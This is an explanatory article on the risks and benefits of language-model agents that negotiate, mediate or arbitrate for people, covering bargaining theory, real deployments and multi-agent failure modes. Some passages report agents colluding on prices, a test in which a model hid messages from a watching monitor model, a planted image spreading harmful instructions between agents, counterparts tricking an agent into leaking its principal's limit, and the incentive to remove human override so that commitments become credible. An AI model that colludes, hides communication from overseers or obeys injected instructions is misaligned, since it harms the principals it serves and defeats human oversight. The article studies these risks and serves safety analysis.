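# Safety concerns when language-model agents negotiate or mediate for people

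## Negotiating and mediating through an AI agent

In a negotiation, parties who want partly different things look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. People have long had others negotiate for them. Lawyers settle lawsuits, estate agents sell houses, unions bargain over wages, and a mediator may carry proposals back and forth when talks stall. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do parts of this work because much of it is reading and writing ordinary language. Vendors sell such systems to companies that want better terms from their suppliers, and since 2026 consumers have been able to have one phone a business for them.

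The *principal* is the person or organisation a model negotiates for, and the *counterpart* is the other side, whether a person or another model. Most of the safety concerns arise because the principal has to live with a deal that software made, often without the principal watching, and the counterpart has to negotiate with software that someone else chose. How much can go wrong depends first on how much authority the model has.

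### Four roles in a dispute

Suppose that a seller and a buyer disagree about the price of a second-hand bicycle, and that a language model comes into it somewhere.

An agent may advise someone buying a bicycle, suggesting what to offer and leaving the decision to the buyer. Bad advice can lead the buyer to overpay or lose the bicycle. The buyer can ignore it, but this safeguard is weaker than it looks because people mostly ask for advice about things they cannot judge well themselves.

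A representative, which is what people usually mean by a negotiating *agent*, makes and answers offers and can accept one. Its mistakes can bind the principal before he has seen them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that in simulated supply negotiations between models, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of cases, while stronger models did so in 0.6% or less. The counterpart can also be harmed, for instance if a seller turns other buyers away because of a deal that the agent had no authority to make.

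Whether a principal can stop an agent depends on what the principal arranged beforehand, such as a limit or a requirement that the agent get approval before closing a deal. Walmart announced both kinds of control in October 2026 for AI agents that shop with it. According to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, customers will be able to cap an agent's spending or approve each transaction, and to revoke its access at any time, though revoking access does not undo a completed purchase. Many transactions have no such check. The National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes agents that buy services, commit funds and accept terms without human review. Large companies do not seem to have settled their internal rules either. The research firm Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives in the spring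 of 2026, and only 18% of their organisations had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve, according to IT-Online's *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (2026).

Under the French Civil Code, a person can give a representative a mandate to act in his name, and the representative may do nothing outside it. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has looked at a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which the user signs a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic has also been asking law firms when an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation and, as Colliander (2026) describes it in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, how a machine can be loyal to its client without mistreating the other side. The reports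 rest on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

A mediator helps both sides reach their own agreement. It cannot impose one, so either party can end the mediation by leaving. But neither party can easily tell if the mediator favors the other side. If the model presents the seller's arguments a little more persuasively than the buyer's, or reveals to the seller what the buyer said in confidence, the buyer may sign a poor deal and still be satisfied with it.

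An arbitrator's decision binds both sides because they agreed in advance to accept it. Neither side can avoid the decision by walking out, so protection has to come from a person who checks the model's work, or from a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private provider of dispute services, relies on a human reviewer. Its AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025, handles construction disputes using only documents. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), both parties have to opt in, the model produces a preliminary decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it, revises it and issues the award.

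Courts have also begun to see cases in which one party suspects that a human arbitrator let software do the deciding. A Canadian court set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance when there are no glaring errors. In California, a claimant who lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve asked a federal court to throw out the award, arguing that the arbitrator had in effect outsourced his authority. The court had not ruled when Globes described the case in *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*. Part of the claimant's evidence is that ChatGPT agreed with him about who wrote the text, which is weak evidence.

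Whether an agent is an adviser or a representative depends as much on how the person uses it as on the software. If a buyer approves every proposed deal without reading it, the agent is acting as his representative, regardless of the settings he chose.

### The bicycle

A seller will take no less than $40 for a bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to $100. These are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept. Any price in between, a range called the *zone of agreement*, leaves both of them better off than no sale. Because the bicycle is worth $40 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, a sale creates a *surplus* of $60. The price determines only how they split it. At $70 they get $30 each, while at $95 the seller gets $55 and the buyer gets $5.

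The buyer and seller both want the sale, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. Game theorists call this a *mixed-motive situation*, and it is why neither toughness nor agreeableness is a safe instruction for an agent. An agent that pushes only on price may lose the sale, and one that aims only to close will accept a bad price. The seller can also try a *commitment*, a move that binds her to $95 so that the buyer must give way or lose the bicycle, but if both sides do this, there is no sale.

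When price is the only issue, every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses, but that changes if they also negotiate the delivery date. Suppose the figures so far are for delivery in two weeks, and the buyer has a cycling trip this weekend. Having the bicycle by Saturday is worth $30 more to him, and delivering it by then is $10 worth of trouble for the seller.

| Delivery | Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Surplus | Price at an equal split | Gain to each |
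|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two weeks | $40 | $100 | $60 | $70 | $30 |
| By Saturday | $50 | $130 | $80 | $90 | $40 |

Early delivery increases the surplus by $20, the difference between its value to the buyer and its cost to the seller. Any price between $80 and $100 with Saturday delivery is better for both than $70 with delivery in two weeks. But somebody has to bring up the delivery date. A buyer gets the worse deal if he keeps quiet about his trip for fear that the seller will charge him for it, or if his agent haggles over the price and treats the date as a detail.

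Which of the many possible deals should they choose? The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950. Write u for what a party gets from the deal and d for what that party gets if there is none. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u of seller − d of seller) × (u of buyer − d of buyer)

For the bicycle with delivery in two weeks and a price p, the product is (p − 40) × (100 − p). This is 20 × 40 = 800 at $60, 30 × 30 = 900 at $70, and 800 again at $80, so the solution is $70. With Saturday delivery the product is (p − 50) × (130 − p), which peaks at 1,600 when the price is $90. Since 1,600 is more than 900, the solution over both issues is Saturday delivery at $90. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions. The rule must not choose a deal if both sides would prefer another available deal. It must treat the sides alike if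 their positions are alike. The result must not depend on the units in which each side measures its own gain, and it must not change when deals that would not have been chosen are removed.

The Nash solution isn't fair in every sense, because someone with poor alternatives gets a poor price. If another buyer offers the seller $60, her minimum rises from $40 to $60 and the solution for delivery in two weeks rises from $70 to $80, even though the bicycle and the first buyer haven't changed. The solution is better used to measure how far an agent's deal is from an even split of what there was to divide.

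It also leaves out the haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what happens when two sides take turns making offers and each loses a fixed share of the value with every round of delay. If the seller opens, she gets this fraction of the surplus:

(1 − b) ÷ (1 − s × b)

Here s and b are the shares of value that the seller and the buyer keep after each round. If both lose 5% a round, the price is about $71, close to Nash's answer. If the seller loses 5% and the buyer loses 20% because of his trip, she gets five sixths of the $60 and the price is $90, even without early delivery.

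Liang and Xu point out that delegation complicates this result, because the patience a principal writes into the agent's instructions can differ from the principal's real cost of waiting. A buyer in a hurry can send an agent that bargains as if it had plenty of time. In their simulations, the patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the surplus was divided. However, both agents knew the settings in that experiment. In a real market, the seller's agent would have good reason to doubt a buyer's claim that he can wait.

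### Why each side hides its limit

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept as little as $40. If the seller learns the buyer's limit, she can ask for $99, and if the buyer learns hers, he can offer $41. So each keeps the limit private and has a reason to misstate it. She says she can't go below $80, and he says he has only $60. If both stick to these claims, they can't agree on a price. They then lose the $60 in combined gains that a sale at any price between $40 and $100 would have produced, even though neither acted foolishly.

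Sensible bargainers can have reason to shade their numbers by a lot. Suppose the seller, whose minimum is $40, can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows only that the buyer's maximum is equally likely to lie anywhere from $40 to $120. At a price p, her expected gain is (p − 40) × (120 − p) ÷ 80, which is largest at $80. The buyer with a maximum of $100 accepts. Half of all possible buyers would refuse, including one with a maximum of $70, even though the bicycle is worth $30 more to him than to her. Asking for $80 is still her best choice, because a lower price would lose her more on the sales she would have made anyway than it would gain her from extra sales.

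Better negotiating procedures help only up to a point. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's valuation is private, and neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is possible, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidizes it. The theorem applies to people and software alike, so even a perfect agent will sometimes fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both sides.

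The IT services company Cognizant has built a demonstration in which ordinary code, rather than a language model, sets the price. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) starts from the concern that a language model may reveal its principal's limit, agree to a bad price or exceed its authority. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) explains the remedy in detail. The buyer's side gives the code a private ceiling, and the seller's side gives it a private floor. The code then either returns the Nash price halfway between them or reports that there is no agreement. If the catalogue price is below the buyer's ceiling, the code uses the catalogue price. For a travel package with a floor of $910 and a ceiling of $1,000, the Nash price is $955.

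The design addresses leaks and agents that overstep, but it does not ensure that people enter truthful numbers. If the bicycle seller enters $80 instead of $40, the price rises from $70 to $90. If the buyer also enters a false number, $60, the code finds no deal.

Even honest agents may fail to agree on a trade that would benefit both sides. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a buyer and a seller who give their agents the same rule for sharing the surplus, while the agents hold different estimates of what the goods are worth to the buyer. In the bicycle example, suppose neither agent may accept less than an even split. The seller's agent uses data about similar customers to estimate the buyer's maximum at $120, so it holds out for $80. The buyer's agent knows the maximum is $100 and will go no higher than $70, so there is no trade even though both agents follow the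 same fair rule. In Xie's model, proof can make the deal possible, but only if it settles the disputed fact, which here is the buyer's maximum. A certificate that the seller's agent follows the fair rule would not help. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often real agents get stuck in this way.

All these examples assume that the agent knows its own principal's number, which is far from certain. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and agents then traded real books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat.

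### Where agents negotiate in late 2026

The largest claims about AI negotiators concern buying from suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that run AI negotiators at scale, on more binding contracts than any human team could handle. Liang and Xu also list Walmart, for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, but they cite a product page from Pactum, which sells the system. They also cite vendors' websites for the negotiating tools they attribute to Boeing and BP. The claims may well be true, but they are not statements by the buyers about what the agents may sign and how the deals turned out.

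The newest large figure also comes from a vendor. In September 2026 Vertice (2026), which sells purchasing software, launched an agent called Ana and announced that it had already negotiated $500 million in spend across more than 4,000 negotiations, an average of about $125,000 each. "Spend" means the total value of the contracts, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent saved or what a human buyer would have paid.

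On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, a system called FishBargain haggles on behalf of individual sellers, according to research cited by Liang and Xu. In the United States, Meta's assistant Muse now phones businesses for paying subscribers. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) lists modest tasks, namely appointments, reservations and waiting on hold. But *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in the Singapore paper The Business Times, describes how Muse offered to call the columnist's internet provider, ask for the retention team and try to lower her bill.

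Muse is also a reason to treat such announcements with caution. In September, while Meta executives were promoting the calls, Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported on internal posts showing that the company was testing a version that handed some requests to people in a call centre. One employee wrote that a tester had learned only afterwards that a human had made the call. It is unclear how often this happened, and it involved a test version, but an outsider who heard that Muse had settled a bill could not have known whether a model had done it.

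Systems described by the organisations that run them show much less bargaining. Walmart has announced tools for shoppers that let agents search and pay, but CNA does not list haggling among their functions. The AAA's arbitrator operates under the association's published rules, but it decides disputes rather than negotiating, and a person signs the award. In experiments on its own staff, with little at stake, Anthropic has let agents close deals over real goods with no human in between. The first, in December 2025, involved 69 employees in San Francisco, and the later book exchange involved 201, by Clubic's count.

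Published accounts disagree about whether agents are ready to negotiate binding deals. PYMNTS wrote in July that the contracts are real and the terms binding. Two months later Cognizant wrote that such systems are not practical yet, not least because people do not trust agents to negotiate binding prices for them. Cognizant has an interest in stressing that distrust, since it promotes a remedy for it. Still, both accounts can be right, because Cognizant had consumers in mind, whereas the procurement vendors serve companies that can write limits into software and absorb the loss from one bad contract among thousands.

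## The argument that these agents create new dangers

The case for worrying about negotiating agents doesn't depend on the agents being stupid or disloyal. Much of it comes from cooperative AI, a field that studies how people and machines with different interests can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. The parties' interests partly conflict, so two agents that each serve their principal faithfully can still produce an outcome that both principals reject.
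2. A principal rarely sees how well or how honestly the agent bargained.
3. One model may act in a very large number of negotiations, sometimes on both sides, so a flaw repeats instead of averaging out.
4. Software may be able to make commitments that people cannot.
5. In high-stakes disputes, nobody can undo an error.

If all five premises hold, delegating negotiations to software is dangerous even if each agent is capable and loyal. Some of the premises follow from logic alone, while others depend on facts about models and markets. Several are also true of human representatives, which matters for whether the dangers are new.

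### Faithful agents and a lost sale

The bicycle sale has $60 of surplus to divide. Suppose each agent can bargain in one of two ways. A firm agent holds out for $45 of the surplus, a price of $85 if it acts for the seller or $55 if it acts for the buyer. A flexible agent accepts what the other side offers, and two flexible agents settle on $70.

| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent is firm |
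|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is flexible | $30 each | Seller $15, buyer $45 |
| Seller's agent is firm | Seller $45, buyer $15 | No sale, $0 each |

An agent earns its principal $45 by being firm with a flexible counterpart, compared with $30 by being flexible. If the counterpart is firm, being flexible earns $15 and being firm earns nothing. Each agent therefore does best by doing the opposite of its counterpart, but it has to choose without knowing the counterpart's choice.

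Let q be the probability that the counterpart is firm. A firm agent then earns 45 × (1 − q) on average, and a flexible one earns 15 × q + 30 × (1 − q). These are equal when q is one half, so if both agents are firm half the time, neither can do better by changing its behavior. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Both agents are firm in a quarter of negotiations, and those sales fail. Each principal expects $22.50, but would have had $30 if both agents had been flexible.

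This can happen without any agent choosing at random. In a market where only 10% of agents are firm, a firm agent earns $40.50 on average and a flexible one earns $28.50, so people switch to firm agents until half of the agents are firm. Greedier agents make the result worse. If a firm agent holds out for $55 instead of $45, then by the same calculation each side is firm five times out of six, about 69% of sales fail, and each principal earns roughly $9 on average.

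The bicycle game also has two equilibria in which nobody loses the sale, because one agent is always firm and the other always gives way. Some other games have no equilibrium that avoids a loss. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give the example of two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2, but congestion costs each car 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they took turns on the motorway, each would average 4. If the passengers value the roads as the cars do, each car has made the best choice for its own passenger, but both passengers are worse off than they could have been. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in a game with only one equilibrium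 the principals' loss can be arbitrarily large, even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes the best reply.

Logic alone shows that faithful agents *can* fail their principals, but not how often they will. The bicycle game gives each agent a single choice, whereas real negotiators who reach a deadlock can back down the next day, and usually should. The sale is lost only if something prevents this, such as a deadline, another buyer, or a position that one side can't abandon. The same reasoning applies to two stubborn people haggling for their relatives, so the the danger isn't specific to software.

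### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most detailed survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research funder Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together to achieve it. A family might send two agents to buy the same bicycle and end up bidding against itself. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. People often use "miscoordination" more loosely, for any failure to reach a deal that both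 sides would have preferred.

In this taxonomy, conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have made one of them better off without hurting the other. The lost bicycle sale is an example, as are lawsuits, wars and overfishing. Even an amicable deal counts as conflict if the agents agree on $70 with delivery in two weeks when both principals would have preferred $90 with delivery by Saturday.

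Collusion means that agents cooperate when they should compete. Petrol stations in Germany widely adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, and where only two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. Agents for several bicycle sellers might similarly learn never to undercut one another, at the buyers' expense.

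Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decline as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from what the agents are trying to achieve and could get worse as agents become more capable.

They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Five are directly relevant to negotiation: information that only one side has, reliance on a few similar models, pressures that favor some kinds of agent (as the bicycle market favored firm ones), problems of commitment and trust, and attacks on the agents themselves. The other two, feedback loops between fast-moving systems and goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, matter more in large networks than between a buyer and a seller. The report catalogues risks and by its own account almost entirely neglects the benefits, so it can't settle whether people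 should use such agents.

### Telling a good deal from a bad one

Suppose the buyer's agent negotiates a price of $85 for a bicycle. If the seller would have gone no lower than $80, the agent did very well. If she would have taken $40, it gave her three quarters of the surplus. The buyer can't tell which happened, because he sees the same bicycle at the same price in both cases. If the agent returns without a deal, he can't tell whether one was possible.

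Because each side hides its limit, people cannot know whether an agent negotiating for them could have got a better deal. The same is true of someone who sells a house through an estate agent and cannot know whether another week would have brought a higher offer.

One advantage of software is that it can keep a complete record of what both sides wrote. A principal who reads the record can catch a lie, a careless promise or an offer that came too early, but he still can't see what the counterpart would have accepted. The record also may not reveal everything that passed between two agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode, while a third model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and weaker models did so less often. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the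 test doesn't show that they would do it on their own.

Some losses are hard to detect. A counterpart might trick an agent into revealing its principal's limit and then make an offer just inside it. The principal gets a deal he considers acceptable and has no reason to investigate.

How much this matters depends on who the principal is. A company with thousands of supplier contracts can give some to an agent and some to its own buyers and compare the average results, but a person buying one bicycle can't. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary users read the records, and whether they notice anything when they do.

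### The same flaw in every negotiation

Human negotiators make different mistakes, which can largely cancel out across many deals. Suppose ten thousand buyers each typically miss the right price by $10, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the average error over all the deals is about ten cents. If the buyers instead all use one model that always concedes $10 too much, the average error is $10 in the sellers' favor.

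A bias learned from training data could have this effect. People often assume that whatever one side gains, the other must lose, and Hammond and colleagues point out that models trained on human text can take on such biases. A model with this bias would treat Saturday delivery as a concession to resist in every such sale.

A phrase that makes one agent give in may also work on every other agent that runs on the same model. This gives people more reason to look for weaknesses in agents than in human negotiators, since a trick that works on one purchasing manager is of little use against the next. In one simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, researchers planted a single doctored image in a network of up to a million agents, and its harmful instructions spread from agent to agent through their routine exchanges.

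The effect of having the same model on both sides is harder to predict. In the bicycle game, two agents that are each firm half the time lose a quarter of the sales if they choose independently, but two copies of one model might not. If the copies always make the same choice, and it is firm half the time, they lose half of the sales and each principal expects only $15. On the other hand, an agent that knows it faces a copy of itself could reason that the copy will choose as it does. Then the only possible results are $30 each and nothing, so it should be flexible. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning, according to Hammond and colleagues, and if agents adopted it, having one model on both sides would save deals. Real copies would also have different instructions from their principals, so their choices would not always match.

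A shared error doesn't average out, as a matter of arithmetic, but whether a few models will handle most negotiations and whether they have flaws large enough to matter are empirical questions. Hammond and colleagues expect concentration because training a leading model costs so much, though they note that new developers had recently built competitive models more cheaply. Human representatives also share some blind spots, because they attend the same law schools and use the same standard contracts, but no single broker conducts ten thousand negotiations at once.

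### Commitments that people cannot make

A seller's agent wins the bicycle game if it can commit to a price of $85 and prove that it has done so, because the buyer's agent can then choose only between $15 of surplus and nothing.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this the center of his theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

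The danger is that both sides commit themselves to a price. In Schelling's example, a buyer and a seller bargain by letter, and each can make a promise that becomes binding when signed. The buyer signs at $16,000, the seller signs at $19,000, and the letters cross in the post. The sale fails, although both would gladly have traded at many other prices. Schelling also noticed that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can arrive in time to deter him.

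People have long used representatives to commit themselves to a bargaining position. A representative whose instructions can't change before the deadline creates such a commitment if the other side knows the instructions are fixed. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled repeatedly seeing the idea used in foreign-aid and military negotiations while he worked in government. But commitments that depend on people tend to have weaknesses. The seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A human delegate also has his own interests, so a seller who hires one needs a contract that both motivates him and strengthens her bargaining position against the buyer. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyzes this problem.

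Software might close some of those gaps. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, such as "I will pay no more than $55", from conditional ones, such as "I will split the surplus evenly if your agent is bound to do the same, and otherwise I will pay no more than $55." A person acting alone usually finds conditional commitments hard to set up, because they bind him to a pattern of behavior rather than a single act. A program can carry out such a pattern exactly. If both bicycle agents ran the conditional rule and could check each other's code, they would get $30 each every time.

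The ability to commit to a course of action also makes threats believable. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that commitments that need both sides' consent, like contracts, may favor cooperation more than those one side can make alone. They also hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them. But this offset is less likely to protect someone whose counterpart has a better agent.

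*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how two AI agents with strong powers of commitment, Alice and Bob, might bargain. In the final phase, each tells the other what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they aren't, as when Alice insists on 50% and Bob on 70%, both carry out what they said they would do, which may mean walking away or fighting.

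Each agent can commit to a program, a procedure that decides its demands using information about the other's program. For example, Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and to accepting no less than half otherwise. The important choices come before the programs are fixed and known to both sides. During that time, each agent can partly bind itself, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, and open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments.

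Closing a channel can make sense for the same reason that being unreachable did in Schelling's example. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has. Until she can, Bob could lock in a high demand, expecting her to adjust to it. If she makes sure she won't hear about his demand, he gains nothing by locking it in early. But Bob can do the same to her, and if both stop listening and commit anyway, they recreate the problem of the crossed letters.

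DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the two sides predict each other correctly or settle into an equilibrium. In the bicycle game, the equilibrium limited lost sales to a quarter, and agents that misjudge each other could lose more or fewer. The model does assume that all commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents are involved. It leaves out what developers might do to make their agents more cooperative, and it gives no estimate of how often bargaining would fail.

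Other theoretical work suggests that commitment needn't end in deadlock. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta follows Schelling in treating commitment as a penalty for backing down, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

It is therefore still unknown whether agents can make the kind of commitments DiGiovanni describes, and this is currently the weakest point in the argument. An agent that writes "my instructions forbid me to go below $85" has proved nothing, because the counterpart can't see the instructions and the principal could rewrite them in a minute. DiGiovanni mentions tools that might change this, including interpretability methods, which examine a model's inner workings and might let one side verify what the other's agent will do. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with such powers were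 not yet widespread.

### When nobody can undo the mistake

Some moves in a negotiation can't be undone. A bad deal on a bicycle costs a few dozen dollars, and the buyer may be able to return it. But an agent that has disclosed its principal's limit can't make the counterpart forget it, and a party that signs away a legal claim usually can't revive it. In a military crisis, a threat carried out by mistake may kill people.

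Some acts are irreversible whether a tired diplomat or a language model carries them out, and no experiment is needed to show this. Irreversibility matters to the argument because it changes how good an agent has to be. A company that signs thousands of contracts can absorb a bad one, but a government that negotiates a single ceasefire has no others to make up for a failure.

Agents' ability to make binding commitments makes these dangers harder to manage. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system could deter an attack only if the other side believed that nobody would stop the launch. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that some commitments are credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, so anyone who wants bargaining power has a reason to remove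 the person who might catch a mistake.

Keeping that person doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead. Neither this system nor Perimeter negotiated or used a language model, so these cases are evidence about how people handle automated decisions, not about how often a negotiating agent would err. The argument needs other evidence for that, and for whether anyone will hand such disputes to agents in the first place.

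People harmed by an agent may have trouble getting compensation, even when money could repair the damage. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should reasonably have expected it, neither may be liable. They also mention proposals for infrastructure that would let people undo an agent's actions. That could work for a purchase or a transfer of funds, but not for a leaked secret or a missile strike.

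## The argument that they help, and that the dangers are old ones

Some economists weigh these dangers against the gains from negotiating agents, which they think could be large because negotiating is expensive and agents could make it cheap. A second, independent argument, drawn mostly from law, is that people have relied on flawed representatives for centuries and already have rules for what happens when one fails them.

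### Deals that cost more to negotiate than they are worth

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a farmer whose neighbor's cattle stray onto his land. Growing a crop there earns the farmer $2 after costs. The cattle destroy $3 worth of the crop, and the neighbor has to pay for the damage. The neighbor would pay up to $3 for the farmer to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. At $2.50, each is 50 cents better off.

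The deal creates only $1 of surplus, and reaching it takes work. Coase noted that trading involves finding the other party, stating terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the cost of this work *transaction costs*. If these costs come to $1.50, it makes sense for both men to forgo the deal, and the farmer goes on planting a crop that the cattle will trample. If software did the same work for ten cents, the deal would go ahead and leave 90 cents to share.

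Coase also showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the use of the land wouldn't depend on who held the legal right. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping it costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3, though the law determines who pays whom. This result, known as the Coase theorem, holds when the parties are rational and transacting costs nothing (Medema, 2020).

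In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. They expect people to use agents in place of human intermediaries and for things nobody would have attempted before. A family that buys a house once a decade deals with professionals who do it every day. They think an AI agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give the family the negotiating power of a frequent buyer. The agent should also be cheaper than a broker, because good human negotiators are scarce and expensive, while software can be copied at almost no cost. Prices could still rise if an agent bargains better with more computing power.

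Agents can also wait. They can start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep many such negotiations going at once. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient party gets a larger share of the surplus, so an agent would help someone who now gives in because haggling is tiring. It wouldn't help a buyer who needs a bicycle by Saturday, because he would still have to meet that deadline.

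Agents might help people get answers to questions they are afraid to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about how the employer will react. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question and disclosing only the relevant answers. Asking about leave would then reveal nothing about the applicant.

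*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes trades across unrelated requests. Two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One cares less about it, so her agent gives way in return for a payment in a currency that agents use among themselves. The agent later spends that currency on something that matters more to her. Two strangers would be unlikely to negotiate such a trade themselves.

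Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes the most ambitious version of this argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. A household with an asthmatic child could have its agent post a price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and each truck's agent would pay or take another route. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a bargaining group almost instantly. Krier suggests that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies, and that governments could provide basic agents to people who can't afford one, as they provide public defenders. The figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but the point about access doesn't depend on them. Someone with a $3,000 dispute can't sensibly pay a lawyer $10,000, so the alternative to an imperfect agent is often no representative at all.

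### What cheap negotiation leaves unsolved

The farmer and the cattle-raiser can fail to agree even when negotiating costs nothing, because each has a reason to misstate the worst terms he would accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers this kind of failure, and a cheaper negotiator doesn't prevent it. Cheaper negotiation brings the world closer to Coase's conditions only where the cost of negotiating was the main obstacle to agreement.

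Larger groups have more trouble reaching a deal. Krier considers a developer who must buy the consent of every homeowner nearby, any of whom could hold out for an absurd sum. He proposes a club in which each owner privately enters the least she would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He writes that exaggerating would risk the deal without raising anyone's payment, but that depends on how the software calculates the offer and divides the money. Suppose two owners would each accept $10,000 and the developer would pay up to $30,000. If the club asks for the sum of the entries and splits it equally, honest owners get $10,000 each. An owner who enters $14,000 raises the total to $24,000, which the developer would still pay, and her own payment to $12,000.

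The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this is hard to fix. When everyone affected has a private valuation and a veto, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead can shrink toward zero as the group grows. Krier also suggests charging people who name high prices a fee proportional to the price. That could work, but only because the owners can't opt out of the fee, so the bargain is no longer purely voluntary.

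Bargaining can also fail when everyone knows the facts. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with machines. Each firm keeps all the savings in wages, but other firms bear most of the loss when its former workers spend less. The firms might all do better if they held back, but each gains by automating, no matter what the others do. Free negotiation doesn't change this, because a firm does best by staying out of any agreement that restrains its rivals.

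When offers take little effort to make, people can also receive more than they can handle. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of employers, who have to sort through far more applications now that AI can customize a cover letter with almost no effort from the applicant. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which both sides use agents. A dozen agents request a license to the same work at the same moment, the creator's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises the price, and all twelve withdraw.

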